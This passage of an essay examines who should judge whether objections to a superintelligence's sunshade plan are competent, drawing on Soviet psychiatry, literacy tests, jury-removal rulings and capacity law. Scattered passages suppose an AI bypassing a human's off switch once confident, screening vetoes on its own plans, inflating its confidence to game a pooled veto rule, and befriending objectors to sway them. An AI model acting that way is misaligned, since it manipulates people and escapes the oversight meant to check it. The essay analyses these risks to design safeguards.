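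If one of these designs worked for a superintelligence, the table of error rates would no longer describe it, because it wouldn't be comparing its own confidence with the human's. That would be a big improvement, but Hudson's AI accepts changes that people request "through designated channels", and somebody has to designate them. If the channel is a veto for everyone on Earth, the designers still have to decide which refusals count. If the people in charge of the sunshade project want it built, they can tell a perfectly corrigible AI to apply a very strict test to refusals, and it will. The people giving the orders then have the conflict of interest, and people have a poor record with tests of this kind.

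### "Sluggish schizophrenia"

In the 1960s and 1970s, Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school in Moscow were widening their idea of schizophrenia, while most Western psychiatrists were narrowing theirs to the most severe cases. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes his concept of "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness that progresses slowly and may show only in indirect signs and small personality changes. According to *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?*, a doctor could make the diagnosis without finding any sign of psychosis.

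Soviet psychiatrists could declare critics of the political system legally incompetent. Doctors said some of these critics had "delusions of reform", which could mean wanting to change how the country was run. Van Voren (2021), in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*, calls sluggish schizophrenia the main diagnosis used against dissidents, and says the psychiatrists behind it caused thousands of people to be hospitalised by force. Hospitals gave some of them large doses of antipsychotics, insulin comas, and electric shocks without anaesthetic.

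Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …*, traces the diagnosis to international networks of experts in the early twentieth century, and argues that its meaning shifted later, after Soviet psychiatry had become isolated. Van Voren adds that a small group of psychiatrists monopolised contact with colleagues abroad. One of them defended the Soviet concept in the *British Medical Journal*, arguing that it was much the same as the Western one. A superintelligence whose reasoning nobody else could follow would be more isolated than the Soviet psychiatrists were, and its idea of a competent objector could shift in the same way without anyone noticing.

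Foreign psychiatrists did eventually notice the abuse, and *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* reports that it was a central issue in the World Psychiatric Association from 1971 to 1989. It also reports that the Soviet Union withdrew in 1983 and returned on conditions six years later. (*Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* says instead that the association excluded the Soviet society in 1984.) Similar abuse has been reported in Russia since. In 2013 a Moscow court ordered compulsory psychiatric treatment for Mikhail Kosenko, who had taken part in a protest against Vladimir Putin, and Amnesty International likened this to Soviet practice. Kosenko did have a mild psychiatric disorder, so his case was harder to judge than that of a healthy dissident. Human rights groups have reported more such orders against people who criticised the invasion of Ukraine.

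Political control of psychiatry doesn't always lead to systematic abuse. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* mentions extensive reports of such abuse in Romania, but says that researchers found no evidence of it in East Germany, where politics and psychiatry were closely linked.

### Literacy tests

Several American states once made people pass a literacy test before they could register to vote. In Mississippi from the mid-1950s, an applicant had to copy out a section of the state constitution and interpret it to the satisfaction of the county registrar, who also chose the section.

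In 1966 the US Supreme Court described how registrars in the South had used such tests. They often gave white applicants an easy version, helped them with the answers, or excused them from the test. One registrar in Louisiana accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as proof that a white applicant could interpret the state constitution. Registrars typically gave Black applicants a hard version and no help, and failed them for a single mistake.

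People who failed could sue, but the court noted that preparing a single case could take up to 6,000 hours of work on registration records. When officials lost, some states brought in a new test. Only registered voters could elect Mississippi's registrars, so the people the registrars failed couldn't vote them out. Objectors to the sunshade would be in a similar position if only people judged competent had to agree to changes to the screen.

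The Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests across much of the South in 1965. According to the US Commission on Civil Rights, about 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered before the Act and about 60 per cent by 1967. Ending the tests doesn't explain the whole increase, since federal officials had also begun registering people and civil rights groups were running registration drives. But literacy can't have risen that much in two years, so most of the newly registered could presumably read before the Act.

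### King Baudouin

At the end of March 1990, the Belgian parliament passed a law allowing abortion in some circumstances. The law needed the signature of King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, who told the prime minister that his conscience would not let him sign. He also asked the government to find a way to enact the law without him.

The constitution had a provision for a king who was unable to reign, and an earlier government had relied on it when the German army held Baudouin's father, Leopold III, during the Second World War. On 4 April the ministers declared Baudouin unable to reign, took over his powers and signed the law themselves. Parliament restored him the next day.

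Nobody thought anything was wrong with the king's mind. He understood the law and had a settled religious objection to it, much like the religious objector to the sunshade. The ministers used a rule about incapacity to get around his refusal because it was available and didn't define "unable".

But Baudouin cooperated, and that makes his case far less troubling than the other two. If ministers had declared an unwilling king incapable, most people would have called it a coup. The ministers also acted in public, and he was reinstated within two days. He wanted only to keep his name off the law, not to prevent it. Some people who would veto the sunshade may want no more than that, and a procedure that let them refuse to take part without blocking the shade would satisfy them. It would not satisfy someone who believes that dimming the sun is wrong whoever does it.

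### Vague tests and interested assessors

The three tests were loose enough to give the result the assessor wanted. A psychiatrist who needed no sign of psychosis could diagnose almost anyone, and "to the satisfaction of the registrar" let the registrar decide however they liked. The capacity tests described earlier are much tighter, but they have loose parts too. The loosest is "use or weigh", which an assessor would need to use against the religious objector.

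The assessors also had something to gain. The Soviet state wanted its critics out of the way, white registrars were protecting white power, and the ministers needed their law to take effect. Nobody independent could reverse the decision quickly. Soviet patients could hardly appeal to the state that wanted them locked up, and Black applicants in Mississippi could go to court, but that took years. Baudouin didn't need an appeal because he agreed with the result.

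These are notorious cases, so they can't show how often assessors with a stake in the outcome go wrong. Doctors and courts find people incapable every day, mostly for ordinary reasons. The cases do show that such an assessor rarely has to break the rules openly. A diagnosis or a failed test makes it look as if someone lost her say because she was incapable, and outsiders may need years to prove otherwise.

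### An assessor with no interest of its own

Defenders of an AI assessor can reply that a well-aligned superintelligence would be nothing like these people, because it would not have to please the secret police or win an election. And if it understood people's minds better than any psychiatrist, it could tell a dissident from someone who is mentally ill.

Some of this is right. Fear and racial prejudice explain much of what the psychiatrists and registrars did, and an AI that gave everyone the same fair reading test would have registered most of the people Mississippi turned away.

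A superintelligence with no interest of its own would still have a stake in the result if it were benevolent. The robot in the off-switch game gains exactly when the human gains, but it bypasses her once it is sure enough of its plan. Likewise, a superintelligence that cared deeply about the victims of warming would want the sunshade built, and the more lives it expected to save, the more it would lose by accepting a veto.

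Understanding people's minds accurately doesn't settle whether their vetoes should count, either. Registrars who gave literacy tests could tell who could read, and still failed qualified voters. And if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an AI could predict everything the religious objector would ever do and still have to decide whether his reverence for the sun is a legitimate reason for his veto or a defect in his reasoning.

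Even a kind and accurate assessor would leave people in an uncomfortable position, since each person would keep her veto only as long as the system judged her fit to hold it. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists domination, unjustified paternalism, deception and coercion among the ways AI assistance can fail. On a view like this, a good result doesn't by itself justify how the system treated the objector.

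The reply also assumes that the superintelligence is well aligned, and people want a veto partly in case it isn't. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that its goal is subtly wrong, and that going ahead with the shade yields a gain of 10 if the goal is right and a loss of 1,000 if the goal is wrong. Suppose the AI also screens the vetoes itself. It screens them perfectly if its goal is right, but dismisses all the sound ones if its goal is wrong. The shade then goes ahead either way, for an average loss of 10.2.

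Suppose a panel of doctors does the screening instead. They are clumsier and let a defective veto block a good shade half the time, but they dismiss all the sound vetoes against a bad shade only one time in twenty. The average result is a gain of 3.9. Half is probably generous to them, since it is hard to catch every defective veto. But even if they never let a good shade through, the average loss would be only 1.

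These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of a wrong goal were one in a thousand, the AI would be the better assessor, with an average gain of about 9 compared with the doctors' 4.9. A separate assessor helps against a system like Carey's, which has the wrong goal but follows its hard-coded rules. A misaligned superintelligence that ignored all rules would ignore any veto, whoever did the screening.

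Whether a superintelligence should screen vetoes on its own plans therefore depends on how sure people can be that its goal is right. Its own assurance is poor evidence, because a system with a subtly wrong goal would probably give the same assurance. The law of undue influence already requires a trusted adviser to explain a deal that is suspiciously good for him. It would be odd to require less of a superintelligence that also decides who is fit to veto its plans.

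## Protecting objectors, and what happens to a discounted veto

American criminal courts already have something close to a screened veto. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so one juror can block a verdict that the other eleven want. The judge can remove a juror who can't do the job, and frustrated jurors may easily persuade themselves that a lone holdout is unfit to serve.

### Juror Cotey

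In August 1997, an Arizona jury was deliberating on fraud charges against the state's governor, Fife Symington. The jurors told the judge in a note that one of them, a woman in her mid-seventies called Cotey, couldn't keep to the subject, needed everything repeated two or three times, and couldn't say what she had just voted for.

The judge questioned all twelve separately. The others agreed that Cotey seemed confused, but some also complained that she wouldn't explain her position, and one said, "we are blocked and blocked and blocked". Cotey told the judge that she was still studying the evidence and didn't like the others bullying her. He found her "either unwilling or unable" to deliberate and replaced her. The new jury convicted Symington on seven counts.

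In *United States of America v. John Fife Symington III* (1999), the Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction by two votes to one. It held that a judge may not dismiss a juror if the evidence shows any reasonable possibility that the request to dismiss her stems from her view of the case. The judge can only tell the jury to keep deliberating or declare a mistrial, after which prosecutors can usually try again with a new jury. The majority allowed that Cotey might not have been competent, but noted that if she had agreed with the other jurors, probably nobody would have noticed that she couldn't explain her views.

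Judge Fitzgerald, dissenting, called this speculation. In 101 pages of interviews, juror after juror had described Cotey losing track of the discussion, and the trial judge's clerks had seen her need help with a lunch menu. She had sometimes agreed with the others and then changed her mind without being able to say why, so he thought her difficulties would have become apparent anyway. He may well have been right about Cotey. The majority's rule is for cases where the judge can't be sure, and it places the risk of a mistake on the people who want the juror removed.

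The same court found the same error in *USA v. Louis Matthews* (2018), where the judge had removed a lone holdout, and in *United States v. Litwin* (2020), where the judge had removed a former criminal defence lawyer after other jurors complained about her. The judge in *Litwin* cited her alleged refusal to deliberate, but hadn't cleared up her alleged confusion about an instruction or given the original jury another chance to deliberate.

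### Juror No. 13

The religious objector to the sunshade resembles Juror No. 13 in the 2017 trial of Corrine Brown, a former member of Congress, for fraud and tax offences. Early in the deliberations, the juror said the Holy Spirit had told him that Brown was not guilty on all charges. The judge questioned him and found him sincere, but removed him for taking directions from an outside source. The reconstituted jury convicted Brown on 18 counts.

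In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Corrinne Brown* (2021), seven of eleven appeal judges ordered a new trial. They held that a judge may remove a juror in this situation only if there is "no substantial possibility" that he is basing his decision on the evidence, a standard they treated as roughly the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Juror No. 13 had repeatedly said he was going by the testimony, and the juror who reported him agreed that he was deliberating. The majority considered his remark no more disqualifying than saying that his conscience or his gut told him Brown was innocent. They cited a survey in which 28 per cent of Americans said God or a higher power talks to them directly, and worried that highly educated judges would mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for misconduct.

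Judge Wilson wrote the main dissent. He thought an appeal court with only a transcript should defer to the trial judge, who had watched the juror answer and concluded that he was sincere but wrong about what he was doing. Wilson also objected that under the majority's rule, a judge needs unambiguous evidence to remove a juror but must stop investigating as soon as the evidence looks ambiguous, which it nearly always does at first. Any juror could therefore avoid removal, he argued, by saying the "magic words" that he is following the evidence. Wilson recalled the hung juries in the 1964 trials of the man accused of murdering the civil rights leader Medgar Evers.

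He also asked what would happen if a juror said that Satan had told him the defendant was guilty. Brown's lawyer conceded that the rule would protect that juror too. In a second dissent, Judge Rosenbaum asked, "Why bother with the trial?"

This is a serious objection to the rule for juries, because a juror with a bad reason can help send somebody to prison. It has less force for vetoes, since an objector can only stop a plan. The closest equivalent to Wilson's juror is someone who agrees to the sunshade because Satan told him to, and screening only vetoes would miss him.

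### Applying the jury rule to the sunshade

If the shade's supporters ask an assessor to examine someone *because* she refused, there will nearly always be a reasonable possibility that the request stems from her view of the shade. Under *Symington*, the woman with dementia and the religious objector would therefore keep their vetoes. The man who fears a weapon could lose his under *Brown* if it were clear beyond reasonable doubt that he had no other reason for refusing, but to keep it he might only have to say that he had studied the engineering and disliked it.

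The Ninth Circuit applied the rule only to complaints about the quality of a juror's thinking, because judges can investigate an outside event, such as a bribe, without asking what she thinks of the case. An assessor could likewise check whether a landlord had threatened to evict an objector unless she cast a veto.

The court also pointed out that judges can question jurors before a trial starts. Similarly, a screen could test everyone before the superintelligence announces a plan, when nobody knows who will object. This would be much fairer but less accurate, because capacity depends on the decision and the day. Someone who passes a general test in January may be unable to follow a particular plan in June.

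Jurors swear to follow the evidence and the law, so a judge can remove one who admits that he won't. The religious objector has sworn no such oath, which is a reason to protect him more than a juror. A reason to protect him less is that nobody else can be asked in his place. A hung jury usually leads to a new trial with twelve different people, but the superintelligence would already have asked all of humanity about the sunshade, so it would have to change the plan and ask the same people again.

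A strict standard of proof also implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Suppose an assessor wants to do the least harm and dismisses a veto only when the probability that it is defective exceeds *t*. She is then treating a wrongful dismissal as

t / (1 − t)

times as bad as a wrongful retention. At 50 per cent, roughly the standard in the Mental Capacity Act, the two mistakes are equally bad. At 95 per cent, one possible reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", a wrongful dismissal is 19 times as bad. The shade's supporters would say that retaining a defective veto could cost millions of lives, so the ratio should favour them. Objectors can reply that a right which weakens whenever other people want something badly enough offers very little protection. Both sides have a point, and the standard of proof can't settle the disagreement.

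### Declaring a president unable

The US Constitution allows power to be taken from a president on grounds of incapacity, even if he objects. Under Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare in writing that the president cannot do his job, and the vice president then immediately becomes acting president. Congress may assign the Cabinet's role to another body.

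The president can reply in writing that he is able to serve. He gets his powers back unless the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet dispute this within four days. If they do, Congress has to decide, normally within 21 days, and only a two-thirds vote in both houses keeps him out of power. If every member voted, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that he also returns to power if Congress lets the deadline pass without voting.

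The vice president has an obvious interest in the result, yet nobody can start the process without him. As a safeguard, the amendment also requires the support of a Cabinet that the president appointed, and eventually of a large majority of elected politicians. King Baudouin's ministers could declare him unable to reign without anyone else's agreement, though he wanted them to do it.

A screen could copy most of this. It could let the superintelligence or its supporters challenge a veto, require a separate body to agree by a large majority, and restore the veto if that body missed its deadline. But the amendment gives the vice president power during the dispute because somebody has to run the country, whereas building a sunshade can wait. A disputed veto should therefore stay in force until the last appeal is over, at least if the construction would be hard to reverse. The project would take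 years, so a three-week delay would matter little.

There is no track record to show how well the amendment works, because nobody has ever invoked Section 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026). Aftergood (2018) quotes the proponents' assurance that the amendment was not for removing "an unpopular or failed President", but Murrill's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* reports that Congress has never defined inability. The procedure also depends heavily on the vice president. The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Understanding presidential disability under the Constitution*, warned that it would "seize up" if the vice president were disabled too. A screen that relied on a single AI assessor would have the same weakness, and would need a way to replace an assessor that had gone wrong.

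### Separate assessors and appeals

In April 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin proposed a standing panel to take over the Cabinet's role. As Schwartz describes in *Dems file 25th Amendment bill amid Trump outbursts*, each party's leaders in Congress would choose half of 16 members, drawn from doctors and former senior officials, and those 16 would choose a chair. Objectors could choose half the members of a similar panel for vetoes. This wouldn't make the members impartial, but it would prevent either side from picking the whole panel.

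Requiring two assessors to agree that an objector lacks capacity would protect objectors further. If the two worked independently and were as accurate as the clinicians in Sessums and colleagues' review, the share of capable people wrongly failed would fall from 5.3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but the share of incapable people caught would also fall, from 42 per cent to 18 per cent. With the structured interview, two assessors would wrongly fail about 0.9 per cent of capable people and catch about 66 per cent of incapable people. Two copies of the same AI would probably give much less protection, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

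An objector whose veto is discounted should be able to appeal, but one with dementia may not remember the decision. Appeals therefore need to start automatically, with someone to argue the objector's side. Similarly, under English law, the cases of many patients detained in psychiatric hospitals go to a tribunal after a certain period even if the patients never apply.

### The case against testing anyone

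Some critics would object to capacity tests even if the assessors were better. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention said that countries must not take this standing away from people for poor decision-making skills. It applied this to voting and jury service as well as medical treatment.

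The committee had two main complaints about tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act. First, authorities apply them in a way that discriminates against disabled people. Second, authorities assume that an assessor can accurately judge how somebody's mind works, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

A superintelligence that could read minds would answer part of the second complaint, because it would know whether the woman with dementia had retained the explanation, and perhaps whether she had used it. It might not know which of her thoughts were errors, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that identifying errors requires assumptions about what people should value. Even an accurate finding that she can't weigh the information wouldn't show that she should lose her say.

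The complaint about discrimination would also still apply if the superintelligence read only the minds of people with a diagnosis. It could instead read everyone's mind and drop the requirement that an impairment cause the failure. Disabled people would presumably still fail more often, but that alone may not make the test unfair. Most people accept eyesight tests for drivers, which blind people fail more often, because driving blind kills others. The shade's supporters would say that a confused veto can kill others too, though that claim depends on a forecast of the climate over the next century, unlike the claim that blind drivers are dangerous.

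Mind-reading could also discourage people from objecting. Courts avoid questioning jurors about their reasoning partly because jurors would speak less freely if they expected others to reveal their arguments. If a machine searched the mind of anyone who refused the shade, many people with sound objections might just say yes.

Other writers think the committee went much too far. In *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that the committee's reading of Article 12 threatens disabled people's other rights, including those to health and life, because it would rule out treating a severely ill person who refuses help. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather (2018) would offer people support first, but keep a competence test and let someone else decide for them if support isn't enough. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they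 declared that they understood it to allow such substitute decisions in some circumstances.

These critics are persuasive about a man in a psychotic crisis who refuses food because he thinks it is poisoned. But they defend capacity tests mainly as a way to protect the person who fails them. That is a reason to test someone who refuses to have her own memory restored, but it gives little support for discounting her veto on the sunshade, because discounting it would be for other people's benefit.

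### Voting without a competence test

Voting law is closer to the sunshade case, because voters also make decisions for other people. The UK's Electoral Administration Act 2006 abolished the rule that a person's mental state could make them legally incapable of voting. The Mental Capacity Act lets others decide about an incapable person's money and medical care, but not how they vote. A woman with severe dementia may therefore vote if she can manage it, but nobody may choose for her if she can't decide.

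American law allows a low bar for competence to vote. Maine's constitution used to bar people under guardianship for mental illness from voting. A federal court struck this down in *Doe v. Rowe* (2001), reasoning that needing a guardian for some decisions didn't show that someone couldn't vote, and that people under guardianship for other reasons had kept the vote. The court accepted that a state could require voters to understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make an individual choice. Paul Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish (2005) turned this standard into a short interview and tried it on 33 people with Alzheimer's disease. Those with mild disease generally did well, those with severe disease did badly, and results for people in between varied.

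The European Court of Human Rights has mostly objected to blanket bans on voting. Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian with manic depression, lost his vote automatically when a court put him under partial guardianship. In *Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court found that this violated his rights because nobody had considered his actual abilities. In 2013 the UN disability committee went further in another Hungarian case, holding that even an individual assessment of voting capacity was discriminatory.

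The European Court of Human Rights has not followed the committee. In 2021 it upheld the loss of voting rights in *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* and *Caamaño Valle v. Spain*, where national courts had assessed the people individually. The Spanish courts had found that the young woman in *Caamaño Valle* was easily influenced and didn't understand what her vote would do. Spain had restored the vote to everyone in her position in 2018, before the ruling. In *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), the court again ruled against an automatic ban.

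Countries can be lenient about who votes because one confused ballot hardly ever changes an election, whereas a veto always changes the result if nobody else has cast one. Still, the standard from *Doe v. Rowe* would be easy to adapt. An objector would need to understand that if she says no, the shade won't go up and the planet will stay hotter than it would with the shade. Very few objectors would lose their veto under this test. The woman with dementia could probably understand this for a few minutes, and the other three objectors certainly could.

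### Ignoring the veto or reducing its weight

If an assessor finds a veto defective, the simplest response is to give it no weight. The people who want the plan then gain the power that the objector loses, so they have a strong reason to look for defects. They could test the woman with dementia late in the day, when many people with her condition are more confused. They might also miss a real flaw in the design that a deluded objector has noticed. An assessor could at least pass the content of the objection to the engineers.

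Reducing a veto's weight is less drastic, but it's not obvious what half a veto would do. One approach is to consider all the doubtful vetoes together. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that each of 14 vetoes is defective, and her mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them is sound is

1 − 0.95¹⁴

or about 51 per cent. For 100 such vetoes, it is 99.4 per cent. If she dismissed all 100 one by one, she would probably be right about 95 of them and would almost certainly have overridden a sound objection, although a single sound objection is supposed to be enough.

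A pooled rule would let doubtful vetoes together block the plan once the chance that at least one was sound passed some limit. This would give power to anyone who could collect many weak objections. A rival could recruit people who are easily confused, and the assessor would have to notice that their refusals were not independent. The superintelligence could also game the rule by exaggerating its confidence. If it claimed to be 99.9 per cent sure that each of the 100 vetoes was unsound, the chance that at least one was sound would appear to fall to about 10 per cent.

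### Waiting for the objector, or helping her decide

Someone who vetoes a plan during a fever or a psychotic episode may be able to decide properly a month later. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone making a decision for another person to consider whether and when that person is likely to regain capacity. Under a veto rule, waiting favours the objector because the plan stays on hold. Waiting also gives other opponents a reason to keep the objector unwell, and the plan's supporters a reason to press for treatment until the objector agrees. An independent doctor should therefore decide on treatment without regard to the veto.

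Waiting works badly for the woman with dementia, who is unlikely to recover. Without a time limit, she would keep a permanent veto even though the assessor had found it defective. If there were a limit, she could only postpone the shade, because its supporters could wait for the limit to expire.

The UN committee prefers supported decision-making, in which a helper explains the choice and works out what the person wants, but the person makes the decision. British Columbia lets people appoint such a helper even if they might fail an ordinary capacity test. The relevant factors under its law are whether the person can express choices and show approval or disapproval, and whether she has a trusting relationship with the helper.

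The helper gains power, particularly if nobody else can interpret what the objector says. An opponent of the sunshade could befriend people with dementia and report that they all refuse. A superintelligence could do the same more effectively by becoming someone's kindest and most patient companion, so that she chooses it as her helper. Under Article 12, support should be free of conflicts of interest, but everybody on Earth has an interest in the sunshade. The best available safeguard may be to give the objector two helpers who disagree about the sunshade and record what she says to each.

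### Deciding on the objector's behalf

An advance directive would let the woman with dementia decide while she was still well. English law allows adults to refuse specified medical treatments in advance. But her directive may conflict with what she wants now. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier wishes of someone with dementia should normally prevail, because they reflect the values that shaped her life. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this neglects the person's present interests. If the woman campaigned for a sunshade ten years ago but now pleads with people to leave the sun alone, Dworkin's view would probably give priority to her earlier support for the sunshade.

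Campaigners on both sides could exploit directives. Opponents could collect signed directives refusing anything a superintelligence ever proposes, while supporters could visit people newly diagnosed with dementia and ask them to accept everything. Requiring each directive to describe a particular plan would prevent both, but most people would then have no directive that applied, because nobody can describe plans that don't exist yet.

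A best-interests decision would let a judge or other official consider what is best for her, taking account of her past and present wishes. The official can still uphold a refusal. In the *Wye Valley* case, the judge found that Mr B lacked capacity to refuse an amputation but did not authorise it, largely because forcing it on him would have violated what mattered to him. The UN committee would replace best interests with the "best interpretation" of a person's will and preferences. That leaves less room for the official's own idea of a good life, though someone must still decide what the person would want.

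Either way, the official gains power. The superintelligence could influence the result by supplying all the evidence about what the shade would do for the objector, or by counting benefits to eight billion people as if they were hers. The official should therefore consider only how the shade would affect her and what she would care about, and should consult people who knew her before the plan existed.

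The last option is to pass the veto to a proxy. If the woman's son already has his own veto over the sunshade, inheriting hers gives him no extra power to block it, because one veto is enough. This differs from an election, where a proxy who could choose for someone else would in effect have two votes. The son gains much more power when the veto covers only her own treatment, since he could then keep her from having her memory restored.

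In the sunshade case, a proxy's most important power is to withdraw her veto. Supporters of the plan wouldn't need to prove anything about her reasons if they could get her a proxy who agreed with them. They might choose a relative who favors the plan, or let the superintelligence spend a few months persuading her son. A rule could let a proxy maintain her refusal alone but require an independent court's approval to withdraw it.
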